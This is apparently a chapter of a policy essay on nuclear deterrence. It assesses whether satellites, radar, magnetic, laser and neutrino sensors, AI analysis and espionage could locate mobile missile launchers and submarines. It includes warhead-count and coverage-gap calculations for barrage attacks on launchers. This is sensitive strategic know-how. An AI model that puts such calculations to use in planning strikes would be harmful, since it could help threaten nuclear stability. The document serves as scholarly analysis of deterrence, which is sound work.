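A mobile launcher is far easier to see than a submarine. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, estimated from photographs that the truck carrying China's DF-31 missile is about 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. Only cloud, darkness and whatever the crew parks under can hide it from above. But the attacker has to search for it mostly with satellites, and each satellite has a given place in view for only a few minutes at a time.

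### Cameras and radar in orbit

A satellite's resolution is the size of the smallest detail it can show, and its swath is the width of the strip of ground it covers in one pass. A wider swath usually means coarser resolution. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes two fleets owned by the American company Planet. More than 150 small Dove satellites photograph the whole Earth every day at a resolution of 4 metres. The 21 SkySats have a resolution of half a metre, but they photograph only chosen places, about six times a day. A DF-31 launcher would be four or five pixels long and less than one pixel wide in a Dove picture. In a SkySat picture it would be 36 pixels by five, which gives a recognition program much more detail to use.

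Cameras also need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran say these conditions hold in about 30% of hours over land. They checked the 2021 weather at four American nuclear bases and found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once in only 64 hours of the year. Pimpale points out that an attacker can wait for good weather. That might work against a few sites close together, but launchers scattered across a continent may never all be under clear sky on the same day.

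Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud. It combines echoes collected along the satellite's path to produce an image as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. Ordinary SAR works best on objects that stand still. To detect moving vehicles, engineers use the Doppler shift, the small change in an echo's frequency when an object moves towards or away from the radar. This is hard from orbit because the satellite moves at about 7 kilometres a second, which shifts the echoes far more than a truck's movement does. Even so, Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected cars moving at only 8 kilometres an hour.

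A truck driving across the radar's line of sight produces almost no Doppler shift. Li calculates that a launcher moving this way at 20 kilometres an hour could disappear from the radar for 36 to 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 metres. If it turned at a busy junction during that time, it might be impossible to tell which of several trucks the radar had been tracking.

### Why orbits fix the gap

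A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in roughly an hour and a half while the planet turns beneath it, so it passes near any one place only a few times a day. The political scientists Lieber and Press calculated in 2017 how often radar satellites could watch the roads of North Korea. They built a digital map of the roads, worked out which stretches mountains would hide from each satellite position, and counted the passes with a good view. From within 1,500 kilometres to either side of the country, a satellite could see 90% of the roads on average. A typical radar satellite makes about 2.5 such passes a day. If the passes are evenly spaced,

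average gap = 24 hours ÷ (number of satellites × useful passes per satellite per day).

Lieber and Press counted 20 military and intelligence radar satellites belonging to the United States and its allies. By this formula, they would pass every 29 minutes on average, close to the shortest gap in the study, 24 minutes. Cutting the gap to five minutes would take about 115 satellites, and cutting it to one minute would take about 576. Better software can change where a satellite points, but the satellite still has to return before it can observe the same area again.

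### How far a launcher can go

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher, which then drives off at 50 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction. After t hours it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(50t)² square kilometres. This area grows with the square of the delay, from about 55 square kilometres after 5 minutes to about 2,000 after 30.

The delay lasts until a weapon arrives, so it has three parts:

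total delay = age of the last sighting + time to analyse and decide + flight time.

Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. Li assumes 14 minutes for a missile fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away. If the last sighting is 30 minutes old, and the decision takes 10 minutes and the flight 20, the launcher will have had an hour to move by the time the missile arrives.

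Li also gives figures for estimating how many warheads it would take to cover an area. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a typical mobile launcher within 2.875 kilometres. It covers about 17 square kilometres of open country, allowing for overlap between warheads, or 5.75 kilometres of road. China had 0.17 kilometres of standard road for each square kilometre of land, according to the official survey that Li used. The table applies these figures to a launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour.

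| Total delay | Area | Warheads if it can go anywhere | Warheads if it keeps to average Chinese roads | Warheads if there is only one road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 55 km² | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 minutes | 428 km² | 26 | 13 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 1,963 km² | 119 | 59 | 9 |
| 60 minutes | 7,854 km² | 476 | 233 | 18 |

On a single road, the number of warheads needed to destroy a launcher grows in proportion to the delay rather than to the square of the delay. A lone mountain road is therefore a poor place to hide if the attacker has seen the launcher enter it. China has built many roads since that survey, which moves the figures in the fourth column towards those in the third.

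Li used this method to ask whether 20 DF-31 launchers could survive if the United States knew exactly where they were when it fired. Destroying each launcher would take two to four warheads if it moved at 20 kilometres an hour, depending on how dense the roads were. It would take 8 to 16 at 40 kilometres an hour, and 40 to 80 at 90, a speed Li considers technically challenging for such a truck. The United States then had 1,632 submarine warheads of this type, so it could have destroyed all 20 launchers even at 90 kilometres an hour. Li concluded that movement alone would not save the launchers and they also had to stay hidden.

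The same attack on China's present 132 intercontinental launchers, at 8 to 16 warheads each, would take between 1,056 and 2,112 warheads. The United States has deployed roughly 1,770 for all purposes. If the satellite saw a launcher 30 minutes before the American missiles took off, the number needed for a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour would rise from 8 to about 80, or more than 10,000 for the whole force, which is far more than the United States has deployed. A weapon that searched the area with its own sensor would need far fewer shots, but American nuclear missiles cannot receive a new target in flight. Fetter and Sankaran explain that the United States has avoided giving them this ability because an enemy might interfere with the signal.

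### What analysis can do within the gap

Faster recognition shortens the delay. Suppose the latest picture is already 30 minutes old, analysts need another 20 minutes to find and confirm the launcher in it, and the missiles then take 14 minutes to arrive. A program that did the analysts' work instantly would cut the delay from 64 minutes to 44, and the area the launcher could be in from about 8,900 square kilometres to 4,200. That would roughly halve the number of warheads needed. If a satellite had also been watching when the missiles took off, the area would be only 428 square kilometres.

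False alarms are as much of a problem on land as at sea. If a recognition program mistook one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher, 300,000 lorries would produce 300 false launchers, and an attacker who used eight warheads on each would use 2,400 warheads on lorries. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program trained to recognise a missile from a slanting view. When testers gave it a near-vertical view of several missiles in 2021, it was right only 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Recognition programs have improved a great deal since then, but nobody can test one on an enemy's wartime deployment beforehand.

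The best possible program also needs some visible difference between a launcher and other vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about the same. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even the sharpest satellite pictures could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones. An analyst might still have identified it by its behaviour, for example if it never made deliveries and always returned to a military base.

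Programs are well suited to learning such routines from years of images, including which roads a missile unit uses, where it stops and which support vehicles go with it. But crews may behave differently in a crisis. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's 2020 report *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* notes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles. A program would therefore have to predict a wartime dispersal from exercises, which may follow different routes and often involve only part of the force.

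Predicting where launchers hide could save an attacker many warheads. Suppose a launcher seen 30 minutes ago could have reached any of 20 tunnels, sheds or underpasses. An attacker who knew all 20, and knew the crew would be in one of them, could aim at those points instead of covering 2,000 square kilometres. If past behaviour showed a 90% chance that the launcher was in one of five, the attacker could aim at only those. But a 10% chance of being wrong about each launcher would leave about 13 of China's 132 intact. If crews drew lots for their shelters and drove in between satellite passes, their choice would be as unpredictable as the submarine captain's coin toss.

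Analysis can also direct satellites to the right places. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, describes how radar satellites detect something suspicious and optical ones then check whether it is a launcher, a supply vehicle or a decoy. When satellites can cover only a small part of a country on each pass, choosing that part well can help as much as having many more satellites.

### Can launchers keep moving between passes?

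A launcher travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in a 24-minute gap between satellite passes. A crew that knows when the next satellite is due can stay out of sight if its shelters are less than 20 kilometres apart. With a five-minute gap, the shelters would have to be no more than about 4 kilometres apart. Lieber and Press recognise this tactic, but think a 24-minute gap leaves North Korean crews little margin for error. They also say that radar satellites do not solve the problem of finding mobile targets.

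MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that other scholars have underestimated mobile missiles by assuming that their crews will operate them badly, and that simple operating habits are enough to protect the missiles today. The disagreement is partly about how well crews would follow a timetable in wartime. Orbits are predictable and even amateurs track secret satellites, so a well-prepared force would probably know when satellites would pass overhead. A force with poor training or few shelters might still be unable to follow the timetable.

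Mobile launchers can no longer hide between satellite passes once the gap approaches zero. In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated how well different radar constellations would detect launchers and how many warheads an attacker would need to cover the remaining uncertainty about their locations. He found that tracking launchers would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total, and that cheap countermeasures would defeat such a system.

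Li reached a similar conclusion about an American plan for 21 radar satellites. A launcher driving 3 metres from a row of three-storey buildings would be visible from less than a quarter of the satellite's possible viewing angles. The crew could also fit the launcher with a box whose flat, slightly tilted sides reflect the radar beam away. If the box cut the launcher's radar reflection to a fifth, the United States would need 50 satellites instead of 21. At a fiftieth, it would need 200, and at the theoretical limit of a thousandth, 2,139. These figures are for a radar with unchanged power and processing. Better software could recover some of the lost range by detecting fainter echoes, but it could not detect a launcher while buildings block the radar beam.

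### The satellites that exist and those on the way

Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office. The study's most capable option, 21 large radar satellites, would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build. Even under the most optimistic assumptions, the satellites could have observed fairly fast-moving vehicles in a given area only 40–67% of the time. Taking still pictures with 1-metre resolution 75% of the time would have required 88 satellites, and each extra one would have cost about $1 billion.

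Radar satellites have become much cheaper since then. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram ones for $5–10 million each, with a resolution as fine as 25 centimetres. Fetter and Sankaran, using a 2021 source, count 18 in orbit, and the company has launched dozens more since. Each can search only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the CBO's large satellites, so matching all 21 would take roughly 2,100 small ones, at $10–20 billion before launch costs. Small antennas are also worse at distinguishing a slow truck from the ground.

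Pimpale estimates that a radar satellite now passes over a given region about every 30 minutes. He reports that the United States is developing a constellation of moving-target radar satellites to replace the E-8 JSTARS radar aircraft, and plans the first launches for 2028. The number of satellites is secret, but one aim is persistent coverage. He thinks the satellites will almost certainly be able to tell a launcher from other trucks, because the aircraft could tell tanks from trucks. That inference is weak, since a launcher resembles a heavy truck much more than a tank does, and the satellites will be much further away than the aircraft was.

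He also argues that engineers could already build a satellite constellation to track trucks continuously across a whole country, without help from AI. If he is right, the attacker mainly lacks satellites in orbit, and better analysis would mostly make them more useful once they were there. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects the breakthrough to come from combining many sources, including drones, phones, security cameras and hacked computers, with AI deciding where to look next. This would fill some gaps between satellite passes, but only where the attacker had access to those sources.

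### Why North Korea is not China

Lieber and Press estimate that a radar satellite passing North Korea can scan up to twelve squares, each 150 kilometres on a side. That is 270,000 square kilometres, more than twice the country's area, but less than 3% of China's and less than 2% of Russia's. An attacker could watch only part of China or Russia, because launchers need roads, supplies and somewhere to hide. If analysts determined that 80% of China's launchers were inside twelve particular squares, one pass could cover them all. The other 20%, about 26 intercontinental launchers, would be elsewhere in the country.

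Aircraft further increase the difference between small and large countries. Radar drones such as the American Global Hawk can observe North Korea from outside its airspace, but most of China and Russia is too far from any border to be observed this way. Russia and China are also developing weapons that could destroy satellites and so lengthen the gaps between passes. Better analysis of existing data therefore threatens a small country with few launchers much more than a large one.

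### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds

The best-known wartime test came in 1991, when Iraq fired 88 Scud missiles from mobile launchers at Israel and the Gulf states. The United States and its allies controlled the air and flew about 1,500 strikes against the Scud force, including its factories and suspected hiding places. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed roughly 20 more. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which the US Air Force commissioned, found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed any. Many of the vehicles the aircraft hit were probably decoys or fuel lorries.

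Better analysis would probably have corrected some of these mistakes. Planners had expected Iraqi crews to prepare slowly and reveal themselves through radar and radio signals, but the crews worked quickly and emitted few signals. A more careful study of how they might adapt could have prepared the allies. A program could have searched maps for the underpasses and culverts where launchers hid, and a good recognition program might have rejected many of the false kills in the cockpit recordings.

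Other failures came from the sensors. On 42 occasions pilots saw a missile being launched, so they knew roughly where the launcher was, but they could make out a target well enough to drop a bomb on only eight of those occasions. Warning satellites also detected the heat of the launches, but nothing tracked the trucks as they drove away. If a warning took five minutes to pass on and an aircraft needed another ten to arrive, a launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 490 square kilometres. Instant analysis would have cut that area to about 220 square kilometres, but the pilot would still have had to find a truck in the dark.

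A later study from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, examined attacks on mobile missiles and recommended both persistent surveillance and a better ability to tell targets apart. AI can do much more to help tell targets apart than to provide persistent surveillance.

The hunt had some effect even without confirmed kills. Iraq's launches fell from about five a day in the first ten days to about one a day afterwards, probably in part because crews spent more time hiding. The drop was useful against conventional missiles, but an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation could not accept one launch a day.

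## Undiscovered signatures and new kinds of sensor

Navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, but a submarine also distorts the Earth's magnetic field and stirs and warms the water around it. Its reactor gives off neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. A far better analyst might find ways to measure a known effect more precisely, for example with better magnetometers. Such an analyst might also design a working sensor for a known effect that nobody has yet used in one, such as a faint wake in radar images, or discover new physics. In each case, analysis can replace hardware only if existing sensors record the trace.

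### Magnetism and gravity

A steel hull becomes weakly magnetised in the Earth's field and adds a small field of its own. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, calculated this field for an American Columbia-class missile submarine, which he modelled as a steel ellipsoid 171 metres long. From a distance, the hull acts like a bar magnet. Its field B at a distance r along the magnet's axis is

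B = μ₀m / (2πr³)

where μ₀ is a constant of nature and m, the strength of the magnet, is about a million ampere-square-metres. Because of the cube, a detector ten times as sensitive reaches only about 2.2 times as far, and one a thousand times as sensitive reaches ten times as far. The table applies the formula to some distances of interest. The Earth's own field is roughly 50,000 nanotesla.

| Distance | Submarine's field, nanotesla | Comparison |
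|---|---|---|
| 1.2 km | 0.12 | Range the maker claims for a current airborne detector |
| 2.7 km | 0.01 | Noise left after processing in an airborne study |
| 6 km | 0.0009 | Range claimed for a Chinese sensor |
| 12.6 km | 0.0001 | Fields from the human brain that hospital sensors measure |
| 500 km | 0.0000000016 | Low orbit |

The detector in the first row is already a quantum magnetometer, a device that measures a magnetic field by its effect on atoms or superconducting circuits. Such devices are often described as a coming breakthrough. The best superconducting sensors can measure far weaker fields than this detector can, but over the sea they also pick up the aircraft's own metal, the rocks below and natural fluctuations in the Earth's field. This supports Sanchez's conclusion that quantum sensors do not address the present limits on detecting submarines.

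Pimpale reports that in 2017 China developed a superconducting detector that could detect submarines from 6 kilometres away. Stefanick says "some claim" the same range, citing a policy brief, the European Leadership Network's *Quantum Technology and Submarine Near-Invulnerability* (2020). A superconducting sensor in a quiet room could easily measure a submarine's field at that distance, but the field would be only about a tenth as strong as the noise left in the airborne study. The figure is therefore plausible as a measure of the sensor's sensitivity, but it is not evidence that anyone has found a submarine from 6 kilometres away.

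If better analysis removed 99% of the noise remaining in the airborne study, the detection range would grow from 2.7 to 12.6 kilometres. By the random-search formula, aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour with today's 1.2-kilometre range would need about 1,040 in the air at once to have a 95% chance of finding a submarine in 10 million square kilometres within a day. With a 12.6-kilometre range, they would need about 99. Coy estimates that watching every ocean continuously would take around a million floating detectors with a 10-kilometre range. Nobody has shown that a program can remove so much of the noise, and wrecks and magnetic rocks would still cause false alarms.

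Even a perfect magnetic detector could miss a submarine. Most of these detectors measure only the total strength of the field, so they register almost nothing where the submarine's field lies at right angles to the Earth's. A navy can also demagnetise its submarines more often, fit coils that cancel the field, or build hulls from titanium, as the Soviet Union sometimes did. Stefanick says a more sensitive detector would be easier to fool with magnetic decoys. He estimates that a submarine's electric field can be detected from only tens of metres away.

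Gravity is no better for finding submarines. A submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces, so it barely changes the local gravitational pull. The small remaining change arises because the hull is heavier at the bottom than at the top, and it also fades with the cube of distance. If the centre of gravity is half a metre below the centre of the displaced water, the pull at 1 kilometre changes by about one part in seven trillion. Gravity surveys from ships and aircraft resolve features 1 to 10 kilometres across, and a large sand wave on the seabed can produce a signal much like a submarine's. Pimpale and Stefanick agree that magnetic sensors would be more useful.

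### Wakes and heat

A vessel moving near the surface makes a V-shaped pattern of waves called a Kelvin wake. In standard wave theory, the height of the largest waves shrinks with the vessel's depth d and speed v in proportion to

e^(−gd/v²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a submarine 100 metres down at 37 kilometres an hour, this factor is about one ten-thousandth. At a patrol speed of 10 kilometres an hour it is about 10⁻⁵⁵, so there is no wave to detect.

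19FortyFive's *China’s Quantum and Kelvin Wake Sensors Could Change Submarine Warfare* reports on a recent Chinese claim about a system for tracking the faint magnetic traces of Kelvin wakes and a quantum magnetic sensor carried by a drone. Moving seawater produces a small magnetic field, so the idea is sound for a fast, shallow submarine. But a slow, deep one makes almost no Kelvin wake, so the wake's magnetic trace disappears too. The article describes both systems as emerging and unproven.

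Other parts of the wake can reach the surface from greater depths. The hull and propeller leave turbulent water behind them and can set off internal waves, which travel along the boundary between lighter and denser layers of water. These waves may slightly change the pattern of surface ripples, which radar satellites can image. Stefanick says radar can detect submarines moving fairly fast at shallow depth, but finds no evidence that it can reliably find slow, deep ones in the open ocean.

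He quotes a Chinese simulation published in 2017, whose results are much more modest than the press reports. In the simulation, radar could detect a wake in suitable conditions, but the chance "decreases dramatically" when the submarine is slower or deeper, or the wind is high. The chance also falls when the radar is far away relative to its speed. For a satellite 750 kilometres from its target and moving at 7.5 kilometres a second, water moving towards the radar at half a metre a second appears about 50 metres from its true position. Because waves move in many directions at once, this smears the image.

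The background includes wind, ship wakes and internal waves caused by tides. Even a perfect radar would miss any submarine wake that died out before reaching the surface, and anything under sea ice.

The heat in a submarine's wake fades even sooner. Suppose a reactor releases 30 megawatts of waste heat into a wake 30 metres across while the submarine travels at 10 kilometres an hour. The water in the wake warms by about 0.004 degrees and rises until it meets water that is just as warm. If the sea gets 0.02 degrees warmer with each metre towards the surface, the wake stops rising after about 20 centimetres. Infrared satellites measure only the top fraction of a millimetre of the sea, so even a perfect one could not detect the warmed water. A drone towing thermometers through the wake might do better, but it would already have to be close behind the submarine.

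19FortyFive's *No Place to Hide* lists another trace, the glow of plankton disturbed by a passing submarine. A satellite could detect it only at night, and only where enough plankton live near both the submarine and the surface.

### Lasers

Lidar measures distance with pulses of laser light. Blue-green light travels furthest in seawater, and a hull can reveal itself by reflecting some of it. The light has to go down and come back up, so the returning signal shrinks with depth d as

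e^(−2kd)

where k is the attenuation, the rate at which the water removes light. For k = 0.05 per metre, a typical value for fairly clear sea, ten times as much laser power adds only about 23 metres of depth. In murky coastal water, with k = 0.2, it adds about 6 metres.

*Non Acoustic Submarine Detection*, a primer from the American think tank CSIS, gives the present limit as 200 metres and says some people project 500. Pimpale gives the same figures and says China is trying to reach 500 metres. Going from 200 to 500 metres would take about ten trillion times as much power at k = 0.05, and about 160,000 times as much even in the clearest ocean water, where k is about 0.02.

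The 200-metre figure is also doubtful for satellites. Suppose a satellite 500 kilometres up sends one-joule pulses and collects the returning light with a one-square-metre mirror, and the hull reflects a tenth of the light reaching it. At k = 0.05, even a perfect detector would receive less than one photon per thousand pulses from a hull 200 metres down. An aircraft flying at 500 metres would receive about a million times as much light, so the figure is more believable for aircraft. A satellite over the clearest water might also detect a hull at that depth, with about a hundred photons returning per pulse. Water clarity therefore matters more than detector quality, and a captain can choose to patrol in murkier water or go deeper.

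Covering a whole ocean is harder still. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need to hit a hull with at least three pulses, which would require about 2,000 pulses a second and a 2-kilowatt laser. That covers only a single line of pulses along the satellite's path. If lines 100 metres apart were enough to cross most hulls, checking 10 million square kilometres once a day would require more than 8,000 such satellites, or fewer with proportionally more powerful lasers.

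Clouds block the light completely, and Pimpale again suggests waiting for good weather. If the sky over each submarine is clear on 40% of days, independently of the others, it will be clear over two submarines at once about one day in six, but over eight at once only about one day in 1,500. An attacker who could follow each submarine after finding it would not need clear sky over all of them on the same day. The defender could also mask or fake the reflections with lights at the sea surface. Stefanick says these lights could be fairly weak.

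Some of the concern about lidar comes from China's plans for an ocean-observing satellite mission called Guanlan. Its scientists described it as a step towards a "transparent ocean", but only down to around the thermocline, the layer where water gets colder quickly with depth. They designed it to measure things like chlorophyll, which does not require the dense, frequent coverage needed to follow a submarine. Sanchez judges that both lidar and space-based sensors would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future.

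### Reactor neutrinos

Neutrinos from a submarine's reactor are the one signature it cannot hide by diving deep, running quietly or staying under sea ice. Nothing can block them, and they spread out evenly, so the number reaching a detector falls only with the square of distance. But a detector stops hardly any of them. Pimpale puts a submarine reactor's output at about 10¹⁸ neutrinos a second and mentions Super-Kamiokande, a Japanese detector that holds 50,000 tonnes of water. Given the known chance that a reactor neutrino will react with water, a perfect detector of that size would record about two a day from a submarine 10 kilometres away, and one every six weeks at 100 kilometres. A nuclear power station 250 kilometres away would produce as many detections as the submarine at 10 kilometres.

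Pimpale is still somewhat optimistic, for two reasons. The first is that an experiment detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only 3 kilograms, by measuring how the neutrinos bounce off whole atomic nuclei. He expects the method could eventually improve on current detectors by a factor of 10,000. But such experiments are done close to powerful reactors, and neutrinos 20 metres from a power-station reactor are more than 100 million times as dense as they would be 10 kilometres from a submarine.

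His other reason is superradiance, a quantum effect in which many atoms act together. He suggests it might shrink neutrino detectors by tens of orders of magnitude, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is physically possible. If it were, submarines with reactors would have no obvious way to hide, and superradiance would be a more serious threat than any of the other methods here.

### Where Pimpale disagrees with the sceptics

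In his longer essay, Pimpale accepts most of the obstacles that Stefanick and Sanchez describe, and says that no single method is decisive. He is bolder in a shorter article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), where he argues that a dense constellation of radar and laser satellites "could sweep the oceans". He adds that only underwater drones could then keep track of what the satellites found. He thinks cost has prevented this so far, and that AI could lower that cost.

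The disagreement about lasers is mostly about scale. A powerful enough laser can detect a hull in clear, shallow water, so cheaper satellites would expose more of the ocean. Pimpale and Stefanick disagree about whether submarines produce enough of a signal for radar to detect. Pimpale infers from research showing that radar can detect wakes in certain conditions that many satellites could detect them everywhere. Stefanick points out that nobody has shown that radar can detect the wakes of submarines moving slowly at depth, as missile submarines do on patrol.

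More satellites would do little to solve that problem. If the wake's signal in one image is a tenth as strong as the noise, an analyst must combine about 100 independent images to make the signal as strong as the noise, but the submarine and its wake move between images. If the wake never reaches the surface, no number of images is enough. The public evidence favors Stefanick's view over Pimpale's, although Pimpale is right that the shallow waters where Russian and Chinese submarines patrol are easier to search.

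They also disagree about timing. Pimpale thinks a country with a big enough lead in AI could build the surveillance system in two to four years. Sanchez expects no threat for decades, but his judgement about satellites and lasers depends on which advances seem plausible, and Pimpale expects AI to change which ones do.

The wake question is unusually well suited to AI because a navy could investigate it without building anything. The navy knows where its own submarines were, and its government may have years of radar images of the same waters. A program could search those images for any pattern that appears above submarines more often than elsewhere. If it found one, satellites already in orbit could immediately be used to detect submarines. To be 95% confident that the method detects at least 99% of submarines, the navy would need about 300 test cases without a miss, covering different seas,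 seasons, depths and speeds.

Pimpale also suggests using Starlink, the large constellation of American internet satellites, as a radar receiver. The satellites cannot send strong enough radar pulses, but they might pick up echoes of pulses from another source. If this worked, it would require much less new hardware, but the submarine would still have to leave a detectable trace on the surface.

### The argument from unimagined discoveries

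One objection to the calculations above is that they cover only ideas people have already had. The history of radar gives this objection some weight. Few air-force planners in 1930 expected to detect bombers too far away to see or hear, but by 1940 Britain relied on doing so. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* compares quantum sensing to radar, which transformed the air war over Europe in the Second World War. It predicts that the new sensors will radically change warfare and could nullify weapons that rely on stealth, including submarines.

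Radar is a better example of an unexploited effect than of unknown physics. Heinrich Hertz showed in the 1880s that metal reflects radio waves, and a German inventor demonstrated a device for detecting ships with them in 1904. Aircraft were an easy target in one respect, because air is almost transparent to radio waves and a metal aircraft reflects them strongly. Radar's history shows that experts can overlook the military use of a known effect for decades, but not that every hidden object has an effect to exploit.

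More recently, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, considered what would happen if by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Ten years at that pace would bring a century of ordinary progress. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, undersea sensing would be fifty years ahead of what people would have expected at the end of that submarine's life. Pruet and colleagues present this as an illustration and say that they avoid predictions, so it is not evidence of how likely such a speed-up is. It does show how vulnerable a navy could be to one, because submarines last for decades and are hard to change.

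A tenfold speed-up would require faster physical work as well as faster thinking. If building instruments and testing them at sea takes 30% of a programme's time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the whole programme only 3.3 times. To reach ten, the physical work would also have to shrink from 30% of the programme's original time to 10%. Simulation could replace some of the trials, but it is least useful for finding an effect that nobody knew to include. Even a century of progress could end up establishing that slow, deep submarines leave no usable trace at the surface.

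Physics also limits what new signatures are possible. Of the four known forces, only gravity and electromagnetism act over distances much larger than an atomic nucleus. Experiments have ruled out any other long-range force on ordinary matter unless it is far weaker than gravity. A new signature would therefore almost certainly have to travel as light, a magnetic or electric field, sound, moving water, drifting chemicals or particles such as neutrinos. Most discoveries would be new combinations of these, or new ways to detect them against background noise.

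Conservation of energy also limits the size of the disturbance. A large submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour needs very roughly 150 kilowatts to push through the water. That energy goes into the water, so some trace always exists, but the wind gives about as much power to the waves on one square kilometre of average ocean. At 37 kilometres an hour, the submarine would put in about 50 times as much power as at 10, which is why speed matters so much for detecting wakes.

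The history of secret research also counts against a hidden breakthrough. The United States and the Soviet Union put a great deal of talent into detecting submarine wakes from space, starting in the 1970s. The United States, Russia and China are still investing in new missile submarines, which would be strange if any of them had found a cheap way to expose its own. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum sensors and submarine invulnerability* notes that earlier fears of transparent oceans did not come true.

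How much this failure proves depends on how good the search was. Suppose someone initially sees a 20% chance that slow, deep submarines leave a wake that radar satellites could reliably detect. If the earlier programmes had a 60% chance of finding such a wake if it existed, their failure lowers the estimate to about 9%. If they had only a 20% chance, because computers were weak and images scarce, their failure lowers the estimate only to about 17%. A superior AI might notice what those researchers missed, so their failure is weaker evidence that an AI would fail than that another human team would.

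### How likely a breakthrough is

We can be more than 95% confident that satellites cannot find submarines by magnetism, gravity or heat, however intelligent the analyst, because the relevant physical laws are well measured and the signals are far too weak. The case against lasers is strong for deep submarines and murky water, but weaker for shallow submarines in clear water, where more powerful satellites would help.

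The limits on detecting submarine wakes by radar are less certain, because they depend on complicated fluid motion and much of the research is secret. Public evidence suggests the method is unlikely to work against slow, deep submarines, but doesn't justify putting the chance as low as one in a thousand. Pimpale's evidence is a better reason to test the idea with AI than to expect it to work. Any probability given for discoveries nobody has imagined is mostly a guess, because there is no list of past cases from which to calculate a rate.

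"Not ruled out" means only that the probability is above zero. For a new signature to expose a submarine fleet, the trace has to exist at patrol depth and speed, a practical sensor has to record it, and a program has to distinguish it from natural events. The attacker then has to prove that the method works and use it before the defender adapts. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all five succeed is about 3%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. So someone who thinks AI will be good at all five steps can reasonably be much more worried than someone who doubts each of them, even if they agree about the physics.

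A 3% chance would be enough reason for a navy to study its own wakes and vary its patrols, but far too low to justify a first strike, because an attacker needs to be nearly certain. Governments may respond to the fear of a breakthrough long before one happens. In *Here and Not*, a dissertation on quantum sensing and nuclear deterrence, Rand (2023) argues that exaggerated expectations can shape nuclear forces even if the technology never becomes feasible.

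## Locating forces through spies, intercepted messages and computer intrusion

An attacker could get a submarine's position from a person who knows it or a file that contains it, instead of detecting the submarine with sensors. Specifying one patch of ocean out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, less than three letters of ordinary computer text. A spy can memorize that, and the warm water and quiet propellers that make a submarine harder to detect don't affect it. This route matters most to the argument that greater intelligence is decisive, because stealing a secret takes persuasion, code-breaking and good guesses but very little hardware.

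Spies, intercepted messages and computer intrusion can locate nuclear forces only if someone knows the location or it is recorded somewhere, the attacker can get that information, and it is still accurate when a weapon arrives.

### Who has a record of the location

The crew of a missile submarine on patrol mostly receives messages and avoids sending them, because a transmission could reveal where the submarine is. Headquarters broadcasts at very low radio frequencies, which penetrate a short way into seawater. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) mentions that crews on American patrols in the 1960s had only a handful of brief communications with home. If the captain also chooses the course within a large assigned area, headquarters has a record only of the area. The submarine's position is stored in its navigation system, which nobody on shore can read until the patrol is over.

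Stolen orders might show that a submarine's patrol area is 500,000 square kilometres. By the random-search formula, a navy would then need about 340 searchers, each with a 10-kilometre sweep width, to have a 95% chance of finding it within a day. Without the orders, the navy would have to search 10 million square kilometres and would need 6,747 searchers. The orders would replace 95% of the searchers, but no navy has 340 to spare for one submarine.

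Knowing when a missile submarine will sail may be more useful to an attacker than knowing its patrol area. An attacker who knew the sailing dates could send one attack submarine to wait outside the port for a few days at a time, instead of committing about three to keep one there all year. The attack submarine would still have to follow the missile submarine by sound after it left port.

Some governments may give their captains less freedom. A government that distrusts its officers might prescribe their routes or demand regular position reports, and a single file on shore could then reveal where the whole fleet is.

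Mobile launchers give eavesdroppers many more messages to intercept than silent submarines do. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, point out that a Soviet launcher traveled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a vehicle carrying supplies and a field kitchen, and at least one security vehicle. The security vehicle might radio back that a road was clear, and the tanker had to arrange where to meet the launcher. The unit probably also reported its location to headquarters from time to time, because a small group of armed men could attack it.

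### The case that hidden forces were never so well hidden

The political scientists Long and Green argue that experts have badly overstated how hard it is to find hidden nuclear forces. They say the United States spent heavily on finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles and had important successes that few scholars noticed.

In the 1950s most strategists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrongly believed that the United States did not know where Soviet bomber bases were. A project called Wringer had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and had produced detailed maps of military sites. Two RAND analysts with access to secret intelligence knew this, and one of them, Andrew Marshall, complained that his colleagues looked like "babes in the woods" to air force audiences. The episode is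 a good reason to be careful with public estimates of what secret services can do. But air bases don't move, so a prisoner's memory of one was still useful years later.

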